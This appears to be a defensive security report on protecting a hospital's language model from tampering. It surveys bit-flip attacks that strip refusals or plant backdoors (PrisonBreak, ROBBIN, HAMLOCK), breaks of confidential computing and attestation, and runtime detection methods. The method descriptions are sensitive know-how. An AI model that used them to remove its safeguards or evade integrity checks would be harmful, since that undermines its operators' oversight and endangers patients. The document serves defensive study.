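PrisonBreak flips bits in a model's weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. It searches for flips that make the model begin a harmful answer and continue with real content, because earlier methods often produced "Sure" followed by a refusal or endless repetition. It also rejects flips that make ordinary answers worse. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones. After 18 flips, Llama3-70B, which is as large as the hospital's model, gave harmful answers to 98% of harmful requests, up from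 8%. Its average accuracy on ordinary tests fell by 2.6 percentage points, a drop that routine use might not reveal.

The Groundhog attack, by Lin and colleagues (a different team from GPUHammer's), makes a model write longer answers. It applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts. The researchers found experts that were much more active when the model was about to end its answer. For each of these experts, they flipped three bits in the router so that it chose that expert less often. Customers who pay by the token would pay for the extra text.

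Groundhog's results vary widely. Mixtral kept most of its accuracy while its answers grew, but the most extensive version of the attack reduced DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy at sorting news stories from 81% to 16%. The paper's headline figure, an average increase of 5,912%, comes from switching experts off by hand. Output counts as "endless" if it reaches a limit, which was 1,024 tokens in most tests. A low limit reduces the attack's harm but may cut off legitimate long answers.

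Researchers have also used bit flips to put backdoors in image classifiers. An attack called OneFlip aims to do this with one bit. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) flip dozens or hundreds of bits in *ROBBIN*, and they tested both methods on physical memory. In their experiments, the trigger is a patch in the corner of a picture, which makes the classifier choose the attacker's label.

| Attack and effect | Models | Flips | Success | Ordinary performance | Attacker must know | Where the bits changed |
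|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBFA: collapse | Seven language models, 1.7 to 14 billion weights | 1 in BF16 | All seven scored 0% on MMLU | Destroyed | Exact weights | Software |
| Invisible Hands: collapse | Six language models, 8-bit and 4-bit | 1 to 24 | Close to random answers | Destroyed | Architecture, plus a public model that uses it | Software |
| TFL: two chosen wrong answers | Three language models, 8 to 14 billion weights | 3 to 14 | Both answers changed in all three | Unclear, no scores from before the attack | Exact weights | No separate results for DDR3 or DDR4 memory |
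| PrisonBreak: lost refusals | Ten language models, 1.5 to 70 billion weights | 5 to 25 | 80% to 98% of 159 harmful requests | 2.3 points lower on average | Exact weights, or those of a close relative | Software; a separate test on five models used GDDR6 |
| Groundhog: runaway output | Mixtral, one of four models attacked with flips | 111 | Answers 48% to 4,990% longer | News sorting 80%, against 84% before | Exact weights | Software |
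| OneFlip: backdoor, as re-tested for ROBBIN | VGG-16 image classifier | 1 planned | 70% to 86% of triggered images | 53% to 75% correct, against 93% before | Exact weights | Real DDR4 |
| ROBBIN: backdoor | ResNet-20 and VGG-16 image classifiers | 70 to 434 in 8-bit versions | About 90% of triggered images | Above 83% correct, against 90% to 94% before | Exact weights and a map of the memory's weak cells | Real DDR4 |

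### What changes in real memory

A simulation can flip any bit in either direction without changing anything else. In real memory, only some cells are weak enough to flip, and a cell that flips only from 0 to 1 won't change if it already holds a 1. Hammering a row can also cause collateral flips, which are unplanned changes to other weak cells in that row.

Roy and colleagues measured how common weak cells were in three 8 GB DDR4 modules from different manufacturers. They found them in about 7% of the 4 KB pages on the first module, 37% on the second and 61% on the third. After about 500 refresh periods of hammering, the same bits flipped each time. An attacker can therefore map a module's weak cells in advance, but the map is useless for another module, even one of the same model.

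Don't Knock, the 2021 attack on a weight file in the page cache, is designed to flip one bit per page. When Roy and colleagues tried it on an 8-bit VGG-16 in the second module, hammering 112 pages flipped 3,409 bits, about 30 for every planned one, and the backdoor worked on only about 63% of triggered images. On the same module, OneFlip's single planned flip and the unplanned flips around it reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 93% to 53%.

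ROBBIN takes collateral flips into account when planning the attack. For each page of weights, the attacker selects up to 20 promising pages of physical memory and tests each one by applying all its known flips to a copy of the model and measuring the result. They keep the placement that most strengthens the backdoor while leaving the model accurate enough, then move on to the next page of weights. ROBBIN's results were similar on all three modules, whereas OneFlip's varied greatly.

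These figures warrant caution, partly because the comparison comes from the team that designed the winning method. The trigger patch also fools an unaltered ResNet-20 62% of the time in the 8-bit version and 49% in the 32-bit version. On the second module, ROBBIN raised these rates to 95% and 90%, so the flips account for only part of the final rates. The 32-bit ResNet-20 fills only 265 pages, while the hospital's 4-bit model would fill about 8.5 million. The researchers left language models to future work.

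PrisonBreak provides the best evidence from real memory for language models. Coalson and colleagues attacked an A6000 GPU and assumed that ECC was off. They restricted the search to flips that the card could produce, and two physical bit locations were enough to make five models comply with 69% to 91% of harmful requests. In their setup, the server moved idle programs' data out of GPU memory and back, which probably let the same two cells change different weights in turn. Weak cells were so rare in this test that collateral flips are very unlikely to have caused problems.

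TFL's hardware evidence is less clear. Guo and colleagues hammered DDR3 and DDR4 modules and found 5.49 million flippable bits, about half flipping from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0. They don't report which of their attacks on the models they completed by hammering memory. The DDR3 machine had 8 GB of memory, half of what the BF16 version of an 8-billion-weight model needs.

*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most alarming claim: flipping one bit remotely, through a login account on the victim's machine, made a small model answer that humans should be exterminated. The paper doesn't identify the type of memory, and it lists more than 61,000 flips for an attack that supposedly changes one bit. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence that the attack works or that changing one bit can have this effect.

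### Why one fragile bit doesn't make a model easy to hijack

SBFA shows that a language model can depend so heavily on one number that changing it makes the model collapse, but a collapsed model is of no use to an attacker who wants to control its answers. Controlling them has usually required several exact changes, and a co-tenant faces obstacles to making each one.

**Knowledge of the weights** would be an obstacle only if the hospital had trained its public model further. Coalson and colleagues tested how much such differences matter by finding flips on one model and applying them to another:

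| Flips found on | Applied to | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier training stage of Tulu3-8B | Tulu3-8B | 8% | 70% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | Llama2-7B, which shares its initial training | 1% | 49% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | Vicuna-7B-v1.5, which has different initial training | 18% | 20% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2-7B, which has a different size | 14% | 16% |

Private training on top of a public model would therefore weaken the attack but might not stop it. Bit flips chosen using a model with different initial training or a different size achieved almost nothing. Quantization is a smaller obstacle. The attacker needs to know how the hospital's compressed copy stores each weight, but someone who knows which tool and settings the hospital used can probably make an identical copy.

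**Placement in memory** is harder, because the weak cell has to line up with the right bit of the chosen weight, and that bit has to start with the right value. At the rate GPUHammer found, an entire A6000 would have fewer than 800 weak cells, and only about one in 16 would line up with the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. GPUThor's much higher rates make a match far easier to find. But its highest rate is more than one weak cell per 4 KB, so an attacker on such a card would probably also face ROBBIN's collateral flips.

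**ECC** corrects single flips, and most of these plans consist of single flips. To get past the A6000's ECC unnoticed, the attacker would need at least three flips within the same eight 16-bit weights, and all of those changes would have to be useful to the attack. None of the attacks on language models in the first table is designed to do that.

**Replicas** limit how many people an attack affects. If ten servers share the hospital's requests equally, bit flips in one server's memory affect about a tenth of the patients. To affect the rest, the attacker has to get onto each of the other servers and map its memory separately. Lin and colleagues suggest that changing a file in a shared page cache would alter every copy of the model that loads from it. They didn't test this, and it wouldn't affect servers that load from their own disks.

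An attacker who can already write to memory freely, for example by taking over the GPU's page tables or a DPU with access to GPU memory, avoids most of these obstacles. They don't need weak cells, they cause no collateral flips, and their changes pass ECC because the memory calculates new check bits for whatever they write. They would also have little reason to limit themselves to 25 bits. Coalson and colleagues compared PrisonBreak with a method that removes refusals by editing between 0.7 and 23.4 billion weights. That method worked on 80% of harmful requests on average and reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.2 points, less than a tenth of the loss PrisonBreak caused. The attacker would still have to prepare the change, reach each replica and avoid any check of the running weights.

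### Defences built into the model

A **range limit** records the smallest and largest normal weight in each layer and rejects or trims any weight outside that range. Storing two numbers per layer takes very little memory, but repeatedly checking the weights while the model runs takes GPU time. The limit would catch the flip from 0.5 to 32,768 and probably many of PrisonBreak's, because that attack concentrates on the three highest exponent bits. It would miss SBFA and TFL, which use only flips that keep weights within the range. Guo and colleagues didn't build a range limit for SBFA, so their results show that an attacker can get around one but not how much it would slow a model.

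An **encoding** stores extra bits with each weight so that a flip produces an invalid pattern. The simplest version adds one parity bit, which records whether the number of ones is odd or even. Parity bits for the hospital's 70 billion weights would take 8.75 GB, adding 6% to the BF16 model but 25% to the 4-bit copy. With ECC on, the A6000 would then have only about 1 GB left for the KV cache and everything else. Parity detects one flip in a weight but misses two, so an attacker who can flip a second bit in the same weight can evade it.

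**Quantization** limits how far one flip can move a weight, but the measured protection is small. TFL needed about as many flips for 8-bit models as for BF16 ones. SBFA still succeeded in 11 of 14 tests in which it could change only 8-bit weights, though Gemma3-12B took five flips on one test and seven on another. Quantized models also keep some parts, such as biases and normalisation weights, in floating-point form, and when SBFA could attack those too, one flip was enough in every test. These parts take up very little memory, so serving software could check them against spare copies, but that wouldn't protect the 8-bit weights.

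A less demanding defence is to **protect only the most sensitive weights**. TFL usually attacks the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for each possible token. When Guo and colleagues protected that layer in Qwen3-8B, TFL moved to other layers. The 8-bit version then needed 17 flips instead of three. The BF16 version needed five instead of four, but it scored 48% on a reading test after the attack, compared with 74% after the attack without protection. The defence didn't stop the attack, but it made the damage easier to notice. Almalky and colleagues ran their own attack on Mistral-7B, protected the weights it had chosen, and repeated the process. Each round took more flips than the last, but the attack kept finding new targets.

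Some protection is possible without changing the model. Roy and colleagues tested a memory allocator that keeps weights off every page known to have weak cells. On the second module, the allocator restored ResNet-20's normal accuracy and reduced the backdoor's success to what the trigger patch achieved alone. However, it would have left 7% of the memory unused on their best module and 61% on their worst. They suggest avoiding only the worst pages, but have not tested that against an attacker who adapts.

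On the GPUs that GPUThor attacked, avoiding every weak page could be just as impractical. If the weak cells are spread evenly, its published rates imply that about a quarter to three-quarters of all 4 KB pages contain at least one. The hospital's 4-bit model already fills about three-quarters of an A6000, so losing even a quarter of the pages would leave almost no room for anything else. The hospital would also have to hammer its own card to find the weak cells, and do so again whenever it rented a different card.

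## Dealing with attackers who have physical access

Someone who can open the hospital's rented server can replace a drive, plug in a card or fit a device between the memory and the board, without needing a weak memory cell or a flaw in a management controller. A technician is well placed to do this because they replace failed parts as part of their job, so opening the case wouldn't look suspicious.

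### What presence at the machine adds

In the simplest physical attack, the attacker removes the drive that holds the model, changes the weights on another computer and puts the drive back. A hash check at loading would catch the change, unless the attacker also alters the program that performs the check, which may be on the same drive. Secure Boot therefore has to cover the checking program as well as the operating system. The disk encryption recommended against BMC intruders also helps against this attack.

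An attacker who puts a malicious card in an expansion slot can try to use DMA just as a hijacked DPU would, without first finding a flaw in the DPU. The IOMMU restricts the card and the DPU in the same way.

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket, where it can record or alter the signals passing through. It works on host memory, which comes in removable modules. GPU memory is much harder to reach this way because it has no such modules. An attacker with an interposer would have to intercept the weights on their way to the GPU or attack the software that loads them.

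Attackers can also make a chip miscalculate by briefly lowering its voltage or hitting it with an electromagnetic pulse or a laser. They usually target a single decision, such as whether a signature is valid, because one well-timed error there can let them load their own software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of confidential computing, cites *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, a 2021 attack of this kind on AMD's protection for virtual machines. That attack is relevant to the server around the GPU, but it doesn't show what a pulse would do to a language model running on the GPU.

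Finally, someone at a chip designer or factory can add a hidden circuit, called a hardware Trojan, before the server is built. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) cites documented backdoors in military-grade programmable chips and in modules that secure a computer's start-up, but acknowledges that such incidents have not been widely observed in AI chips.

### HAMLOCK's divided backdoor

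HAMLOCK is a laboratory attack that splits a backdoor between an image classifier and the chip that runs it. The trigger is a three-by-three-pixel square in a picture. The researchers change the weights of one to three neurons so that those neurons produce unusually large values when the square is present. The altered model still classifies the picture correctly, so a tester finds no wrong answers.

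The rest of the backdoor is in the chip, where one added circuit monitors the chosen neurons. It needs to read only the sign bit or the eight exponent bits of each 32-bit value. If every monitored neuron crosses its threshold, a second circuit increases the exponent of the score for the attacker's chosen label, so that label gets the highest score.

Amgain and colleagues tested three image-recognition networks, LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, on four public image datasets. With the doctored chip, the one-neuron version misclassified every triggered image. The three-neuron version, which is harder to find by inspecting neurons, succeeded on 93% to 100% of them. Without the chip, the altered models gave the attacker's label for at most 0.6% of triggered images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points.

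The researchers then tried several published defences:

| Defence | Result against HAMLOCK |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which scan a model for a backdoor | Flagged none of the altered models |
| IBD-PSC and TED, which use a model's internal values to spot triggered pictures | About as accurate as guessing |
| STRIP and BBCal, which use only inputs and outputs | Close to guessing in most tests, with or without the chip |
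| Retraining the model or removing little-used neurons | Attack still worked on 89.5% to 100% of triggered images |

The second row is the most informative because IBD-PSC and TED caught nearly all the pictures containing the trigger for an ordinary backdoor used for comparison. Neural Cleanse and MNTD missed that backdoor too. According to the paper's text, retraining left the attack 100% effective in every setting, but the results show this only for the one-neuron version.

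The claim that nobody could detect the circuits has weaker support. The researchers estimated with chip-design software that the circuits would add at most 0.1% to a chip's area, and would increase its power use by up to 1.1% in the one-neuron version and 3.4% in the three-neuron version. They argue that normal variation between chips would hide such differences, but they did not test any hardware inspection methods.

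HAMLOCK also assumes that a customer orders a custom chip for a small device and gives the model to the chip's manufacturer. The paper excludes GPUs. If the hospital loads verified weights onto a standard GPU, a Trojan in the GPU that relies on altered neurons won't work unless the publisher's file already contained them. A Trojan that doesn't rely on changes to the model would still be a danger, but it would have to carry out more of the attack in hardware.

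In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, says he expects the monitoring circuit to also work on custom chips that run language models, and that his group is developing such attacks. He recommends inspecting finished chips for Trojans and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

### How confidential computing works

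Ordinary disk encryption stops protecting the weights once the server has decrypted them into memory. Confidential computing continues the protection while the program runs, and gives the customer evidence of what the machine loaded. It normally protects a virtual machine, a complete software computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the cloud company's program that runs virtual machines, is not supposed to be able to read or change a protected one. For the hospital, the process would work like this:

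1. The hospital prepares an image containing the operating system and the serving software. When the cloud company starts it, a trusted part of the processor computes a hash of the image, called the measurement.
2. The processor creates an encryption key for the virtual machine and keeps it inside the chip. It encrypts data on the way to memory and decrypts it on the way back, so the hypervisor and the memory modules handle only encrypted data.
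3. The virtual machine requests an attestation report. The report contains the measurement, the firmware version, settings such as whether debugging is on, and a random number from the hospital that prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The processor signs the report with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
4. The hospital's key server, which runs elsewhere, checks the signature and compares the report with a list of approved values. If everything matches, it sends the key that unlocks the weights, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read it.
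5. The virtual machine decrypts the weight files, checks their hashes and loads them.

Withholding the weights works best for a secret model. The hospital's model is public, so a dishonest operator could download another copy, alter it and run it without needing a key. The hospital's application should therefore also send patients' questions only to a virtual machine that has passed the check. The system prompt can be included in the measured image, or sent later with a signature that the measured software verifies.

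Attestation usually happens once and covers the software loaded at startup. If someone breaks into the serving program an hour later, the earlier report still matches the expected values.

The GPU needs its own protection because the model's arithmetic happens there. In NVIDIA's confidential computing, the GPU produces a separate attestation report. After the virtual machine checks the report, it and the GPU set up an encrypted connection, so the hypervisor can't read or alter the weights as they cross the server. The GPU also blocks the host from reaching the protected part of its memory. Whether the GPU also encrypts that memory depends on the product, so the hospital should ask.

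The hospital has to check that both reports belong to the same server, because a GPU report proves only that a genuine protected GPU exists somewhere. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own.

### Encrypted memory can still change

Encryption hides data but doesn't necessarily reveal tampering. Server processors typically encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, using a method called AES-XTS. The encrypted form of a block depends on the key, the address and the data. If someone alters an encrypted block, the processor decrypts it to 16 bytes of nonsense and continues without an error.

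An attacker who wants a particular answer gains little from making the model output nonsense. A 16-byte block holds eight BF16 weights, and scrambling it gives each weight a 50% chance of having its top exponent bit set. The chance that at least one weight has that bit set is 1 − (1/2)^8, or 99.6%, so the attacker would probably damage the model without steering it toward that answer.

Replay gives the attacker more control. They save an encrypted block, wait until the program writes something new at the same address, and then put the old block back. It decrypts correctly because the key and address haven't changed. If an updated system prompt were stored at the same addresses as the old one, an attacker could in principle restore the old version, such as one written before a drug recall.

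To detect altered blocks, the processor has to store a cryptographic check value with each one. To detect replay, it also needs a counter or something similar that shows which version is the latest. Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects part of a program (the "enclave"), once had these protections on desktop processors. Chuang and colleagues explain that server processors lost them when protected memory grew from 512 MB to 1 TB. The hospital's 140 GB model would not have fitted in the older design's protected memory.

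AES-XTS is also deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted block. An attacker who watches the memory long enough can build a dictionary that matches encrypted blocks to their original data.

### Three devices on the memory bus

Researchers have known about attacks on the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and its memory, since at least *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019). According to Chuang and colleagues, the equipment for that attack cost about $170,000. Companies that rely on enclaves have cited such prices to argue that physical attacks are unrealistic, but three attacks published in 2025 largely undermined that argument.

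Battering RAM uses an interposer that a team at KU Leuven built for less than 50 euros. The device changes the address signals so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The attacker can then reach protected data through an address they are allowed to access. Intel and AMD had fixed BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, in software, but the new device creates the duplicate address in hardware. According to Intel, Battering RAM lets the attacker read and write any memory that SGX protects. Of the three attacks, it is therefore the most direct threat to integrity.

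WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, uses an interposer to record encrypted data from an SGX server without altering it. The attacker then uses the dictionary method to recover secrets, including the keys that sign attestation reports. Both attacks work on an older generation of Intel servers with DDR4 memory.

TEE.fail extends WireTap to current servers with DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also needs administrator control of the host. The setup can monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the researchers modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel.

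Researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. The key let them sign an attestation report for any software on any computer. They demonstrated this on two applications built with Phala Network's dstack toolkit, including an interface to a language model. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

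An attacker who can read protected memory but not change it can still defeat the hospital's integrity check. The attacker takes the key from one server, runs an altered model on another, and uses the key to send the hospital a correctly signed report describing the genuine model.

AMD's processors were also vulnerable. Zen 5, the newest AMD server generation tested, hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor but not from a device on the bus. The researchers recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

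### Fabricked, an attack without hardware

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that gives a cloud operator similar power with software alone. The attack targets SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines, and requires control of the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware. AMD tells customers they don't need to trust either one.

SEV-SNP blocks forbidden writes with a table that records who may access each 4 KB page of memory. AMD's security processor, a small computer inside the main chip, fills in this table when the protection starts. The entries travel over Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the chip. The start-up firmware sets some of the fabric's routing rules and is then supposed to have them locked.

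The researchers' altered firmware skipped the lock. Their hypervisor then changed the routes so that the security processor's entries never reached memory. The processor reported that the protection was on, although the table still contained whatever the attacker had put there.

The researchers used this in two attacks. In the first, they waited until a virtual machine had passed attestation and then turned on its debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read and change the machine's memory. A single bit in an encrypted block controls this mode. The researchers couldn't choose the decrypted value, but each time they scrambled the block, they had a 50% chance of setting the bit. Over 1,006 trials, they needed an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. In the second attack, they started an altered image and replaced its measurement with that of a genuine one, which worked every time.

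At the hospital, a dishonest operator could use the first method to alter the serving program after the check, and then use that program to alter the weights in GPU memory, without attacking the GPU's own protection.

Schlüter and colleagues tested the attack only on a Zen 5 processor on one motherboard, not in a commercial cloud. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD published firmware fixes for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 in April 2026, about eight months after the researchers told the company about the attack.

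| Attack | Access needed | Cost | Systems | Read or write | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Brief physical access to fit a device | Under €50 | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon with DDR4; AMD also issued a notice | Both | Out of scope; Intel suggests an optional integrity mode on newer chips |
| WireTap | Physical access | Not given by Intel | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon with DDR4 | Read, including attestation keys | Out of scope |
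| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the host's software | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5; all with DDR5 | Read, including Intel attestation keys | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| Fabricked | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware | No special equipment | AMD SEV-SNP, tested on Zen 5 | Both | Firmware updates for Zen 3 to Zen 5 |

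These are all laboratory demonstrations, though TEE.fail's targets included software that organisations use. None of the researchers reports anyone using the attacks to change a deployed model.

The hospital's key server should accept an AMD machine only if its firmware includes the Fabricked fix, but that check isn't enough on its own. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another attack on SEV-SNP through Infinity Fabric, in which the hypervisor makes the security processor write values the attacker controls. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) shows that SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees fail if the operator leaves on simultaneous multithreading, which lets one processor core run two tasks at once. Turning it off can slow the machine somewhat. *AMD SEV-SNP* also cites a 2026 paper on using software alone to extract the secret from which some Zen 3 chips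 derive their attestation keys. On a chip with that weakness, even a report showing the latest firmware might be false.

### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

AMD treated Fabricked as a flaw to repair, but it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In its reply to the two earlier attacks, Intel says it has stated since 2021 that its memory encryption does not protect integrity or prevent replay if the attacker has physical access. It did not plan to list those attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

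The vendors have a technical reason for this boundary, since check values and counters for a terabyte of memory take up space and slow every access. Intel has also indicated that an update can't change the encryption method in existing processors, and SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers agree no software or firmware patch can stop their attack. Vendors designed these products for data centres with guards and locked doors, and left physical security to the operator.

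Critics object that customers buy confidential computing so they don't have to trust the operator. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the technology is meant to separate the company running a chip from the company securing it, and argues that physical access is the threat enclaves should stop. Chuang and colleagues found the widest gap in blockchain networks, some of which accept any machine with a valid attestation report, wherever it is. In those networks, the attacker may own the server and keep it at home.

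Intel and AMD state the limit in their documents, so the products meet their specifications. But a hospital that hears only that its cloud company "cannot access" its data would reasonably expect more protection. Confidential computing with current fixes still makes tampering much harder for another customer or a remote administrator. Stopping a technician who can fit an interposer depends on the building's physical security.

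Intel's integrity mode, available on 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, can give additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which make two addresses point to the same memory. It wouldn't stop TEE.fail, which changes nothing in memory. The hospital should ask for the mode to be turned on, since customers don't get it automatically.

### Controls at the site

Fitting an interposer normally means shutting down the server, opening the case and removing a memory module. Each step gives the cloud company a chance to stop the attacker or notice them later.

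Nobody should work alone on a server that holds customers' models. The door can require two badges, and the two people should come from different teams so that one manager can't assign both. This adds a second person's wages to every repair, and the two technicians can still conspire. At a small data centre with one person on the night shift, a failed server might have to wait until morning.

Cameras should cover the open server as well as the door, because a technician who is allowed in will look normal entering the room even if they plan to tamper with the server. The company should store the recordings and door logs where technicians can't delete them, and match every entry to a repair order. If a server shuts down with no repair order, the company should find out why before putting it back into service.

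Tamper-evident cases have numbered seals that break when someone opens the case, or a switch that records the opening even when the power is off, but they don't keep anyone out. An attacker may bring a replacement seal, so the inspector has to compare the number on the seal with a record kept elsewhere.

**Inventory checks** compare the parts in a server with those the company installed. Software can list the serial numbers of drives, cards and memory modules, but an interposer may pass along the real module's details, and a malicious card can copy a genuine serial number. Someone therefore has to open the server and compare the board with a photograph. If a company runs 10,000 servers and inspects the 1% that shut down without explanation each month, two people spending half an hour on each server would work a combined 100 hours a month.

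Repairs need particular care because they give an attacker a good excuse to bring in a part. The cloud company should keep spares in locked storage and pick them at random, so that a supplier who has doctored one card can't predict where it will go. Random selection wouldn't help if the whole batch were altered. When a card comes back from an outside repair shop, the company should reinstall and check its firmware, as it would between customers.

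Disposal rules are usually meant to protect secrets, but they also help prevent tampering, because a discarded drive may contain an administrator's password or the key that signs the hospital's prompts. The company should destroy or securely erase drives before they leave the building, even if that means losing the warranty refund on a faulty one. It should also withdraw attestation approval from any processor it sells or scraps, since the next owner could take as long as they need to extract its attestation key.

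### What the hospital has to trust

A hospital that rents a server can check signatures and measurements remotely, but it can't see who has opened the case. Location checks reduce this problem by linking an attestation report to a known place. Chuang and colleagues report that several services adopted such checks after learning of TEE.fail. A stricter version accepts only listed processors known to be in secure buildings. Intel says platform owners can support this by showing which machines' certificates they hold.

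The hospital could ask the cloud company for the identities of the processors in its data centre and have the key server reject all others. A key stolen from a server in someone's garage would then be useless against the hospital, but the cloud company's own technician could still steal a working key from a listed processor. The list also has to change whenever the company replaces a processor, or the repaired server won't be able to start the model.

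The hospital must place some trust in the chipmakers, because they control the keys that authenticate every attestation report and the firmware that produces it. Attestation can't expose a Trojan added during manufacture, since the altered chip would still have a genuine key. The hospital has no practical way to inspect a GPU for such a Trojan, so it has to rely on NVIDIA and its factories.

The cloud company's guards, technicians and repair shops are easier to ask about. The contract can require two-person access, a report of every time someone opened the hospital's servers, and an independent auditor's visit to the building. The auditor may be there for only one day, but can compare months of door logs with repair orders. If the hospital finds this arrangement unacceptable, it can buy a server and lock it in its own basement, where its own staff would hold the keys.

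## Detecting a changed model or prompt and restoring it

A signature check at loading can't detect later changes, and the hospital's model may run for weeks after it loads. If someone gets past the locks and changes the model while it runs, the hospital needs another way to notice. It can choose from four kinds of check.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehash the weights in GPU memory | Any changed bit in the weights | Changes to the prompt, KV cache or program code | About a second of GPU time per check |
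| Ask questions with known answers | Changes that affect many answers, whatever the cause | Backdoors whose trigger isn't in the questions | Minutes to hours of ordinary running time |
| Compare answers with a second copy of the model | Changes to one copy, including backdoors that real requests trigger | Changes that both copies share | GPUs for the second copy |
| Watch hardware signals | Some attacks in progress, and altered firmware at start-up | Writes that the hardware treats as legitimate | Little computing, but staff time for false alarms |

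The published detection rates come from laboratory tests, mostly ones in which researchers flipped bits in software. No public report appears to describe any of these checks detecting an attack on a deployed model's weights.

### Rehashing the weights

Split across two GPUs, the hospital's 140 GB model puts 70 GB on each. Suppose each GPU can read its memory at 3.35 TB/s, a typical speed for a high-end data-centre card. Reading all the weights once then takes at least:

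70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 0.021 seconds

Both GPUs can do this at the same time. They already read nearly all the model's weights to produce each token, so a 21-millisecond read adds about as much memory traffic as generating one more token. Memory bandwidth alone doesn't prevent the hospital from checking every minute.

Hashing the weights takes longer than reading them because the GPU also has to compute the hash. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) speeds this up by splitting the weights into 8 KB blocks, hashing many blocks at once, and combining the results in pairs until one hash remains. On an A6000 GPU, this was up to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU, which took up to 26 seconds for the paper's largest model (8.6 GB). If both figures refer to the same hash function, the GPU took about 0.1 seconds. At that rate, each of the hospital's GPUs would need about 0.8 seconds per check, or 1.3%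 of its time if it checked every minute.

The method also has to fit in memory. One version copied the whole model into a continuous block of memory, which is impossible on an 80 GB card that already holds 70 GB of weights. The fastest version hashed the weights where they were and needed 54 MB of extra memory for the 8.6 GB model.

Serving software may rearrange or compress weights as it loads them, so a hash of GPU memory may not match the hash of the file. The hospital can load a verified file on a machine it trusts, using the same software and settings, and record the hash of that machine's GPU memory as the reference.

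Periodic checks leave gaps in which an attacker could change the weights and then change them back. *SILK* (2026) proposes circuits that check weights each time the chip reads them. The design added 0.41% to the running time of a model with half a billion weights, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional design. An operator can't add these circuits to an existing GPU.

### Checking what the model computes

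*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) detects changes by running a fixed text through the model and comparing the last layer's output with a stored reference. Any difference means that something in the calculation has changed, so this method should also catch altered arithmetic code, such as GPUBreach's change to cuBLAS, which a hash of the weights would miss.

The researchers flipped 500,000 random bits, one at a time, in each of ten models. Longer test texts caught more of the flips but took more time, as these results for Llama 3.1 8B show:

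| Length of test text | Flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 tokens | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 200 tokens | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 98.1% | 17.0% |

With 200 tokens, detection ranged from 91.1% to 99.8% across the ten models. The paper's summary claims more than 94% detection, but five of the ten models fell below that. The added time ranged from 1.0% to 7.7%, assuming a check after every answer, so a check every few minutes would add much less.

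The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the models predicted text. The researchers tested LM-Fix against PrisonBreak, an attack that removes refusals, on one model. LM-Fix detected the attack every time, even when the attack flipped as few as five bits.

However, random flips are a poor guide to what an attacker can do. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), an unaltered robot completed a task in 14 of 20 attempts. It succeeded in 16 of 20 after 100 random flips, but in none after changes equivalent to 100 chosen flips. An attacker who can set exact weights might build a backdoor that changes how the model processes LM-Fix's test text so little that rounding hides the difference. Tahmasivand and colleagues tested bit flips but did not test such backdoors.

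RADAR, an older method, stores a small checksum for each group of weights. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports tests of RADAR on language models with groups of 512 weights. RADAR added little time while the models processed a prompt, but the time it added while they generated an answer varied greatly between models.

The cached system prompt needs its own check. Yamamoto and Matsuura hash each cached block when it is complete and again whenever a request reuses it. Their program caught all 120 bit flips they injected and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without flips. It had no measurable effect on speed, but they tested one request at a time on a computer whose processor and GPU share memory.

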